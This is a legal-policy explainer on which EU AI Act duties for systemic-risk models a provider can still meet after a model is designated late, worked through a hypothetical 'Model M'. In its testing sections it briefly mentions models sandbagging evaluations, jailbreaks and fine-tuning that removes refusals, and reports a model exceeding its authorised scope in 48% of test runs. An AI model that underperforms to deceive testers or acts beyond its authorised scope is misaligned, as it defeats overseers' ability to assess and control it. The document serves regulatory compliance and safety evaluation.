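# Which EU Obligations for AI Models with Systemic Risk Can Still Be Met After Release

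## What duties does a systemic-risk model carry, and how can a released model acquire them?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider has duties about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have further duties about testing, risk, incidents and security.

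A provider usually knows before training begins that its model will fall into the systemic-risk category. But a model can also enter that category months after release. The provider then has duties for a model it has already trained, and some of those duties may require steps it can no longer take.

A model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. In pre-training, a computer works through trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model's general abilities come from this stage. The provider then trains it further on a smaller, more selective set of material so that it follows instructions, uses tools or refuses certain requests. After this training, some providers release the model only through an interface and keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish the weights for download,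 and from then on anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

Providers often continue training a model after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of one lifecycle. The Commission therefore considers an updated version to be the same model. The guidelines are a non-binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

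### The eight duties

Four duties fall on every provider under Article 53(1). The full wording, as amended to July 2026, is in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*; in plain terms:

- (a) The provider writes technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keeps it current, and hands it to the authorities on request.
- (b) The provider gives companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems the information they need, and keeps that information current.
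- (c) The provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have reserved their works.
- (d) The provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more under Article 55(1):

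- (a) The provider evaluates the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- (b) The provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use.
- (c) The provider tracks, documents and reports serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
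- (d) The provider keeps the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

A "systemic risk" is, roughly, a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

Neither list contains an explicit deadline tied to release. But two of the duties extend to work already done by the time a model is released. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use, and the documentation under Article 53(1)(a) has to cover the training process.

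### How a released model comes under Article 55

A model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

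A provider can usually tell before release that these duties will apply. It allocates its computing capacity before the pre-training run starts, so it can estimate the total training compute in advance, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can then plan its tests, safeguards and record-keeping around the duties.

Designation under Article 52(4) disrupts that order. The Commission may designate a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts who support enforcement. It bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins its list with the number of parameters (the model's size), the quality or size of the data set, the training computation, and the kinds of input and output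 the model handles. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also gives as examples the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. In answers to companies' questions, the Commission has added that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Several of these can change even if the weights stay the same. A popular model gains users, and developers connect it to new tools. Testers may also find better ways to prompt a model and discover that it can do more than its provider thought. A provider's correct assessment of its model can therefore become outdated within months.

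It is less clear how far the Commission's power to designate models reaches. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the Annex XIII criteria remain tied to a definition of systemic risk that covers only the most advanced models, although much less advanced ones can produce manipulation, discrimination or false output at scale. This suggests that the Commission may struggle to designate a weaker model that is very widely used. The text leaves some room to do so, because Article 51(1)(b) covers equivalent capabilities "or an impact". But the Act's own definition still ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a provider would have grounds to contest the designation. The paper also points out that advances in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and in computing efficiency have weakened the 10^25 threshold. That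 makes designation more important, since capable models will presumably fall below the threshold more often.

A different kind of designation, under Article 52(1), applies to providers that should have notified the Commission and did not. Perhaps a provider left out the computation it used to generate private synthetic training data, which counts towards the total. The Commission is recognising a status the model already had, so it applies the Article 55 duties from the moment the model first met the condition, whereas after an Article 52(4) designation it applies them from the moment it informs the provider. A provider that failed to notify could therefore have been in breach for a year of duties it did not know it had. The Commission may also fine it for the failure to notify.

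A released model acquires the systemic-risk duties without being designated if its own provider trains it past 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission tells providers whose estimate falls below that threshold to keep monitoring their computation throughout the model's lifecycle, and to notify it if the running total crosses the threshold. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate.

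It is unclear whether computation after release should count. Recital 111 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide interpretation but do not bind) includes in the total computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Read strictly, this means the count stops at release. In the Guidelines, the European Commission quotes this passage but adopts a broader general rule that providers count all computation that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It does not explain how this rule fits with the words "prior to deployment".

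Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and six months later spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on further training. The Commission would count both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify. The strict reading excludes the later training, so the total stays at 9 × 10^24 and the provider does not have to notify.

The Commission's reading seems stronger. "Including" does not mean "consisting only of", and Article 51(2), which is binding, unlike the recital, has no cut-off at release. A cut-off would also reward a provider for releasing early and doing the rest of the training afterwards. Still, the drafters put those words in the recital, so the other reading remains possible, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*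 (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, observes that many of the most consequential provisions on these models allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

The dispute may matter less than it first appears, since the Commission could try to designate the same model under Article 52(4). It would then have to justify the designation under the Annex XIII criteria instead of relying on a presumption, and the duties would start when it made its decision rather than when the model crossed the threshold.

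There are some rarer routes too. A provider may persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and later lose that status because the facts have changed. The Commission can also amend the threshold itself, and a lower one could catch models already in use. (If a different company modifies a model heavily enough, that company becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on duties of its own. The original provider's position does not change.)

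The Commission does not appear to have designated any model so far. By early December 2026, neither a designation decision nor a list of systemic-risk models had come to light. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to ensure that such a list is published and to keep it up to date. This doesn't prove that there are no designations, since the same paragraph protects confidential business information. But the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November 2026, covers the first enforcement actions and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, and does not mention a designation or a qualified alert. The panel's experts took up their posts only in June 2026.

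The AI Office already treats some providers as having systemic-risk models. According to the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked those providers additional questions about Article 55. Most of them presumably notified the Commission themselves. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes a year of receiving information from the makers of the most advanced models and holding technical dialogues with them. There is therefore some experience with notification, but so far no example of late designation that anyone outside the Commission can examine.

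### What late classification adds

How much a provider has to catch up on depends on whether its model is closed or open-source.

The provider of a closed model, whose weights it does not release, has owed all four Article 53 duties from the start (models released before August 2025 have until August 2027). It should therefore already have technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a training summary. Classification as a systemic-risk model adds the four Article 55 duties and requires the technical documentation to include the items in the second section of Annex XI, such as details of evaluations and adversarial testing.

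The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin reported 20 missing training summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, for example, but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, though it allowed that OpenAI might not owe a separate one if Luna is Sol's base model. Some providers that are designated late will probably have to fill gaps in their Article 53 compliance while taking on the systemic-risk duties.

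An open-source provider has more to do than other providers, even if it has followed every rule. It may skip the technical documentation and the downstream information if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, it publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage, and it charges for none of this. A provider outside the EU may also do without an authorised representative inside it. All of these exemptions end when the model becomes one with systemic risk. They never covered the copyright policy or the training summary because, as the European Commission reasons, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider dealt with copyright. A provider that had no duty to document its training can therefore owe a full account of it from one day to the next, perhaps a year or more after the training ended.

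### Model M

Model M is a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common approximation (six operations per parameter per token), its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than two-thirds of the threshold, so the presumption did not apply and the provider had nothing to notify. The provider released the model through an interface in March 2026 and kept the weights. New tests then show that the model is more capable than the provider had found, and the Commission designates it under Article 52(4) on 15 January 2027.

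This case assumes that the designation stands, which is somewhat generous to the European Commission. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change as capabilities increase, so a model of modest size from March 2026 might have to be comparable to the best models of January 2027, or else qualify through its reach. The provider could well contest the decision. It could also ask the Commission to reassess, but not before 15 July 2027 and only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

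The company broke no rule by choosing the data, running the training and keeping or deleting records without Article 55 in mind, because the article did not apply to it at the time. Each duty now receives one of three grades. A duty is *met in full* if the provider can perform it completely on Model M as it stands, and *met in part* if the provider can do only some of what it involves. It is *no longer met* if performing it depended on a moment that has passed, a choice made in training, or a record that nobody kept. The grades cover only what a provider can still do, not whether the law excuses the rest.

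## From what date do the duties apply, and which steps should already have been taken?

Model M has been on the market for about ten months when the Commission designates it. The Article 55 duties apply from that day, and the Act gives the provider no time to prepare. But companies normally do much of the work to meet these duties before release. It therefore matters whether the provider was required to take those steps before designation, and what it can do in their place.

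### How the start date depends on the route

The duties start when a model enters the systemic-risk category. A model can enter it during training, on the day its computation passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model designated under Article 52(4) enters it only when the European Commission informs the provider.

Suppose a company trains a model past 10^25 FLOP on 1 October 2025, releases it in January 2026 and never notifies the Commission, which finds out and designates the model on 15 January 2027. The company's duties apply from October 2025, so it should have assessed the model's risks before release and has been in breach for more than fifteen months. Model M's provider, which hears from the Commission on the same day, has much the same work ahead of it but no past breach to answer for.

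Model M's position has a weak point, because the threshold only creates a presumption and a model below it can still have high-impact capabilities. If Model M already matched the best models in March 2026 and nobody noticed, then on a literal reading it was in the systemic-risk category at release, and the duties applied from then. This probably won't matter in practice, since the Commission would count only from 15 January, but a court could disagree.

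A provider that persuades the Commission to treat its model as an exception still had to fulfil the duties until the Commission informed it of that decision.

### Models released before August 2025

The chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers of models released before that date must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027.

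The date is less clear if the Commission designates one of these legacy models before the deadline. Suppose Model M had been released in March 2025. The Guidelines' rule on designation has no exception for older models, which points to 15 January 2027. But Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without excluding Article 55, and it depends on when the provider released the model, not on when it entered the systemic-risk category. That points to 2 August 2027, 199 days later.

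The case for the later date is stronger. Article 111(3) is binding and the Guidelines are not, and the European Commission applies the paragraph to legacy models throughout their lifecycle. A designation would still have some effect in the half-year before that date, because it would put the model on the public list and start the period after which the provider can request a reassessment. Article 111(2) applies the Act to older high-risk AI systems "only if" their design changes significantly, but Article 111(3) contains no such exemption. It sets a date by which the provider must have finished taking the necessary steps, and a provider that did nothing until July 2027 could hardly claim to have been taking them.

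Somewhat oddly, a model released in March 2025 gets more than six months to comply, while the same model released a year later gets none. If the Commission designated both on 3 August 2027, neither would get any extra time.

The provider of a legacy model doesn't lose the deadline by training the model further, since the Commission regards the result as the same model. (The Commission also excuses these providers from some retraining, which matters mainly for copyright.)

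The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several of its dates, but not those for the duties on general-purpose AI models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose AI models was to Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Article 111(3) is unchanged, as is the start date of August 2025, listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also concludes that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties on these models.

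### Why most of the duties are continuous

Article 55 sets no dates. Under the recitals, providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission interprets that lifecycle broadly because developers compress models, merge their weights and train new models on the output of old ones, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

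Model M's risk assessment is ongoing work, not a one-time task that its provider missed in March 2026. It consists of lighter checks most of the time and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. This mostly helps a late provider, which can begin in January 2027 and do all of the work from then on. The same is true of mitigation, incident tracking and security.

The broad definition also has a drawback for the provider. In the Act, placing on the market means the *first* time a provider makes a model available in the EU. If version 1.1 of Model M is still Model M, releasing it is not a new placing on the market, and the provider can't use the update to take pre-release steps it missed. Only a model from a new pre-training run would have its own release date.

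### The Code's steps before release

A late provider has missed dates set by the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to demonstrate that they comply. The code schedules four steps before the release of a model with systemic risk: a Framework, a full risk assessment, a decision that the risks are acceptable, and a Model Report.

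The **Framework** is the provider's written account of how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. It defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It also includes an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The provider must confirm the Framework, by obtaining the approvals its own governance rules require, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before release.

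Neither date fits Model M, whose provider never had to notify and released the model long ago. The provider can still write a Framework now and meet this requirement in full, because the document mostly concerns how the company works, not what it did in 2025 or 2026. Four weeks from designation seems a sensible target, by analogy with notification. A company that already has a Framework for another model only needs to revise it.

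Signatories must review the Framework at least every twelve months, counting from the release of the model. If this is taken literally, Model M's first review falls due in March 2027, only a few weeks after its provider has finished writing the Framework.

In a full risk assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them (partly by testing the model) and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Code requires this "at least" before release, and again whenever the Model Report needs an update, so assessments after release are a normal part of the scheme. The provider can reuse any earlier work that still holds, and can also learn from ten months of real use, which was impossible before release. However, it can no longer find a danger before the public is exposed to it.

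Signatories may proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Model M has already been released, but its provider still supplies it through an interface and can decide whether to continue, restrict access or withdraw the model.

On a strict reading, the provider must switch the model off from 15 January until the end of the assessment, because it has not yet determined that the risks are acceptable. The wording supports this reading, but it would shut down every late-designated model for weeks or months, whatever its risks, and the Code's recitals call for measures in proportion to the risk. A more workable course would be for the provider to make a provisional determination within days, using the evidence that led to the designation, and to limit the capabilities of most concern until it has finished the assessment. It is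 not clear whether the AI Office would accept that, since there is no known case of a late designation.

The provider should give the AI Office a **Model Report** by the day of release. In it, the provider describes the model, justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and gives the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

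Measure 7.6, the procedure for updating a Report, is the closest fit for a late provider. Signatories must update when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their original justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained tools, people use it in materially different ways, or better testing methods have shown that the old assessment was wrong. Much the same developments can lead the Commission to designate a model. The provider has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it learns of them to complete the update. The update must be based on a new full assessment and cover everything that an original Report covers, so a provider that follows this procedure ends up with a complete Report.

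Measure 7.6 doesn't fit perfectly, because it presupposes an earlier Report and Model M has none. The provider must also explain how it decided to proceed with the model. It should say that it released the model in March 2026 without following the process in the Code, because Article 55 did not apply to it.

The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter allows a signatory to submit a Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. But the interim version must already contain the detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, which the provider can't write before it has assessed them. The extra days are therefore useful to a provider that has done the assessment and still has to write it up.

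Once the provider has caught up, it must complete a new assessment and update its Report before releasing any upgrade that would materially undermine the justification in the Report. If Model M is among its most capable models, the provider must generally also give the AI Office an updated Report every six months.

### Responsibility for risk inside the company

A late provider can meet Commitment 8 of the Code in full at any time, because it concerns how the company is organised. Signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the risk management is adequate. In a large company, these might go to a board committee, the heads of research and product, a chief risk officer who runs neither research nor product, and the head of internal audit. In a small company, a single board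 member can oversee risk management.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing capacity. It must take appropriate measures to promote a healthy risk culture, such as reminding workers every year how it protects whistleblowers. Such a culture takes time to build, but the Code sets no date by which the measures must have worked.

Assigning responsibilities is a sensible first step, since the Framework has to describe who holds each one. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from late October, includes a detailed checklist for this.

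### Providers outside the Code

If Model M's provider has not signed the Code, it can show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), which Eduverse reproduces. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. This format suits a late provider, which can list each pre-release step, state what it did instead and when, and argue that the result protects the public equally well. The provider should also expect closer supervision, with more requests for information and for access to test the model.

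Missing these dates has little legal effect by itself, because the Act does not require a Framework to exist two weeks before release. A provider breaches the Act by failing to evaluate the model, deal with its risks, report incidents or secure it. Following the Code is one way for a provider to show that it does these things. Even full adherence to the Code does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act, as the European Union confirmed when it amended the Act in 2026.

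### Is there an implied grace period?

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, gives companies time to adjust after a designation. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, those three services got four months from their designation in August 2026 to comply with additional duties. As under the AI Act, these duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The AI Act has no such adjustment period for designated models, which raises the question of whether a court should read one into it.

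The comparison is mostly an argument against inferring a grace period for designated models, because EU lawmakers have written grace periods into the Act when they wanted them. They included one for legacy models, and when they reopened the Act in 2026 they added another for marking AI output but none for designated models. A delay would also defeat much of the purpose of designation, since people are already using the model.

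The provider should also have some warning before the letter of 15 January. When the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments against classification, it first sends a draft decision, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the company a right to be heard. The same right ought to apply before a designation.

Nobody can carry out a full evaluation on the day a letter arrives, so if the duties require complete performance at once, even the most diligent provider will be in breach that day. It also seems unfair that providers of legacy models had two years to prepare, while Model M's provider, which had no reason to think Article 55 applied, gets no time at all. In July 2025 the Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had not yet released a model with systemic risk. But it made that promise for the period when the rules were new, and Mätzler treats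 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, as the end of the grace period.

The case against a fixed period seems stronger, if only because a court would have to invent its length. But the provider may not need one. Article 55(1)(c) requires incident reports "without undue delay", not instantly, and a duty to evaluate a model by state-of-the-art methods must allow for the time those methods take. On this reading, the provider must start every task on 15 January and finish each as quickly as a competent company could. It can name the people responsible and open a channel for incident reports within days. A full evaluation will take longer, and the provider would do well to send the AI Office a plan with dates for it at the start.

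### Model M's calendar

The dates below assume that the provider has signed the Code and that the Commission informs it of the designation on the day of the decision.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The Article 55 duties begin | The Act, as the Commission interprets it |
| 12 February 2027 | The provider confirms its Framework | The Code, by analogy: four weeks after notification |
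| 19 February 2027 | The AI Office has access to the Framework | The Code: five business days after confirmation |
| March 2027 | The provider reviews the Framework for the first time | The Code, taken literally: twelve months after release |
| No fixed date | The provider submits its first Model Report | The Code, by analogy: a reasonable time, as for an update |
| 15 July 2027 | The provider may ask the Commission to reassess the designation | Article 52(5) of the Act |

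The legacy deadline of 2 August 2027 makes no difference to Model M, because its provider released it in March 2026.

By 15 July the provider will have owed the duties for six months, and nothing in the Act suspends them while the Commission considers the request for reassessment. Under Article 52(5), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A sharp fall in the number of users might qualify, as might progress elsewhere that leaves Model M far behind the most advanced models. An argument that the Commission misjudged the model in January would not qualify because it isn't new, and the provider would have to take it to the EU courts instead.

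The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess at all. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If it declines to reassess, the Act sets no new waiting period, so the provider could presumably ask again as soon as it had better reasons.

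## Can a model be properly evaluated and adversarially tested after release?

The first duty in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act is to test the model. The provider must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document its adversarial testing. Tests run the same way on stored weights however long ago the model was released, so Model M's provider can meet this duty in full if it has kept the weights and a few other things. It can no longer test the model before release, but the binding text doesn't require that of a provider designated later.

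"State of the art" presumably refers to the day of the test. A provider that starts testing in January 2027 can't rely on methods that were good enough in March 2026, so it probably has to meet a higher standard than it would have at release.

### What Appendix 3 of the Code requires

The Act does not say what a proper evaluation must include. Appendix 3 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, specifies this for the full risk assessment, beginning with the quality of the tests. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which it was run, which requires enough repetitions and no test questions in the training data. It has external validity if the result is a good indication of how the model behaves in other settings. It must also be reproducible, so that another team with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

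The provider then has to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. This covers better prompts, more computing time per answer, extra tools and additional training. At a minimum, the testers must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and match the tools and software with which customers are likely to use it. They also have to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by "sandbagging" (performing below its ability because it is being tested).

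A provider that relies on safeguards to argue that its model's risk is acceptable must test those safeguards by attacking them. Typical attacks are jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and fine-tuning that trains the refusals away. The more the provider depends on a safeguard in this argument, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

The testers need technical skill and knowledge of a field relevant to the risk, such as virology or computer security. A doctorate, a published test method or three years in the field would each indicate that someone is qualified. Testers should also get adequate computing capacity and engineering help, partly because software bugs and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. They need enough time as well, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

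Independent external evaluators must also test the model. The provider may go without them if it has searched properly, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If Model M's provider opens such a call on Monday 18 January 2027, the call closes on 12 February, and 20 business days of testing would then end on 12 March. That is eight weeks after designation, not counting public holidays or the time needed to agree contracts.

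All of this can be done after release, and a late provider may find the external tests easier to do well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators got one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In periods that short, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and have no time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. The paper gives the launch schedule as one reason for short access, and adds that a model can change so much during a 20-day test before release that the evaluators end up with a different version from the one the public gets. Model M's provider has no launch date to meet and can keep a version unchanged for as long as the tests take.

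The provider would have to give these evaluators more than a customer account. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a commercial interface can hide what a model is capable of, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. They distinguish three levels of access:

- "Black-box" evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes on a version without refusals.
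- "Grey-box" evaluators can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each next token.
- "White-box" evaluators can inspect and alter its internal workings.

The paper suggests the second level for significant jumps in capability and the third when a release decision depends on the result. Model M arguably falls under the third, since its provider has to decide whether to keep supplying it.

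A related duty begins only at release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Model M's provider can open this programme as soon as it publishes its selection criteria.

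### What the provider must have kept

| Item | Why testers need it | If it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of each version in use | Every test runs on them | Nobody can test that version |
| The version with the fewest safeguards | It shows what a user could get after defeating the refusals | The provider can fine-tune the current version until it stops refusing |
| Code, questions and settings of earlier tests | Others can reproduce the old results and compare them with new ones | The old results lose most of their value, but new tests can replace them |
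| System prompts (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) | They affect what the model refuses and how it behaves | Testers can use the current prompt but can't explain past behaviour |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | They show when a capability appeared | The provider would have to repeat the training |

Only the first item is essential, and any company that still sells access to its model has it. The Code calls for a version with few safeguards "if it exists". This is often a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A provider that deleted its copy can make a substitute through extra training, but testers should treat it with some caution because that training may also damage or add abilities.

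Outsiders depend on the provider to keep old versions available for testing. METR, a research organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks, revised its test suite in January 2026 and wanted to retest earlier models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers only 14 of the 33 models in the previous edition. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some needed significant changes to the test software, and some had never been close enough to the frontier to affect the trend. The provider of a model like Model M would do well to keep available any version it may still have to explain.

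### What late tests can do better

A test score depends on both the model's weights and the harness, the software around the model that determines which tools it can use and what information it retains from one step to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes an example from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

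ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, and the 99.9% run also cost less. At low reasoning effort, the gap was far larger, at 17.5% against 98.0%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one.

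The right figure depends on the purpose. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, so its standard harness makes sense. Evaluations under the Code are meant to show what a capable user could get out of the model, so the higher figure is the relevant one. A provider that tested only with a minimal harness would have badly underestimated what its model could do.

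Gains like these don't require the provider to change the weights, so they can appear long after release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then ran the same model with its reasoning retained and reported a higher score than that of Anthropic's Opus 5. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, soon used its own harness to raise Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% without Anthropic's help, according to its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The two Opus 5 figures may come from different sets of games, since outsiders can practise on the published ones, but a difference of almost 70 points is hard to explain that way.

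The effect is not always so large. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes in about half of attempts. When METR compared two harnesses on the same tasks, two of five models did significantly better with the older one. But on the revised suite of tasks, the three models it ran in both harnesses got nearly the same results. The choice of tasks mattered more. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and a GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6, mostly because of the new tasks and random noise. These estimates are rough (GPT-5's new range is 117 to 480 minutes), but they suggest that the results of even a competent evaluation from March 2026 could be much too high or too low by January 2027.

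Harnesses probably matter most in long tasks, where a model has to build on its earlier steps. Some of the most worrying uses, such as extended cyberattacks, are tasks like this.

Late testers can also draw on the ten months of real use. The Code tells a provider to match the expected use of its model, which before release is partly guesswork based on similar models. Model M's provider can see which tools its customers connect and test those combinations. It can also collect the jailbreaks that have circulated. The Code asks how far safeguards "are or have been circumvented", and a provider with a released model has much better evidence on that. (It needs to have kept enough usage data, and privacy law limits what it may look at.)

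Some tests exist only because of an earlier incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation informed by one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and check whether it exceeds its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without production safeguards. The figure for Astra was 0%. Model M's provider could likewise run a test from 2027 on weights from 2026 with the safeguards removed.

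Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, go further and argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. In their view, this assumption fails for agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision. If they are right, the results of pre-release tests would soon have been out of date, and Model M's provider would have had to repeat much of the work anyway.

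### What testing after release cannot do

The strongest legal argument that the provider has missed something comes from the European Commission's Recital 114, which calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". It is too late to do those pre-release evaluations for Model M. But "in particular" implies that evaluations at other times count too, and a recital can't add a deadline that the article leaves out. The grade for Article 55(1)(a) therefore remains *met in full*.

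The practical loss from testing a model only after release is larger than the legal one, because the results come too late to change the decision to release it. If Model M turns out to give real help with a biological weapon, its provider can restrict or withdraw it in February 2027 but can't take back the answers users received in the summer of 2026.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must define acceptable risk in advance, so that they can't relax their standards when a launch approaches. A late provider writes its risk tiers when it already knows a good deal about the model, including the evidence that led to the designation, and has paying customers to lose. It could easily set the limit just above Model M's current level. The best available remedy is to fix the tiers and pass marks before running the new tests, and to send a dated copy to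 the AI Office.

Outside observers may also hold the gap against the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules on external evaluators with the practices of eight AI companies. Good tests in 2027 won't improve Model M's record on testing before deployment.

**Tests during training.** Some of the Code's lighter checks may be due during training. These checks needn't meet the standards of Appendix 3, so missing them doesn't undermine the full evaluation. They can still show whether a dangerous ability grew steadily or appeared late, perhaps after one particular round of training. A provider that saved checkpoints can run the checks now. For a model of Model M's size, one copy of the weights is about 140 gigabytes (70 billion parameters at two bytes each), so keeping twenty would have taken less than three terabytes.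 A provider that didn't save checkpoints would have to repeat the training to recreate them, at enormous cost.

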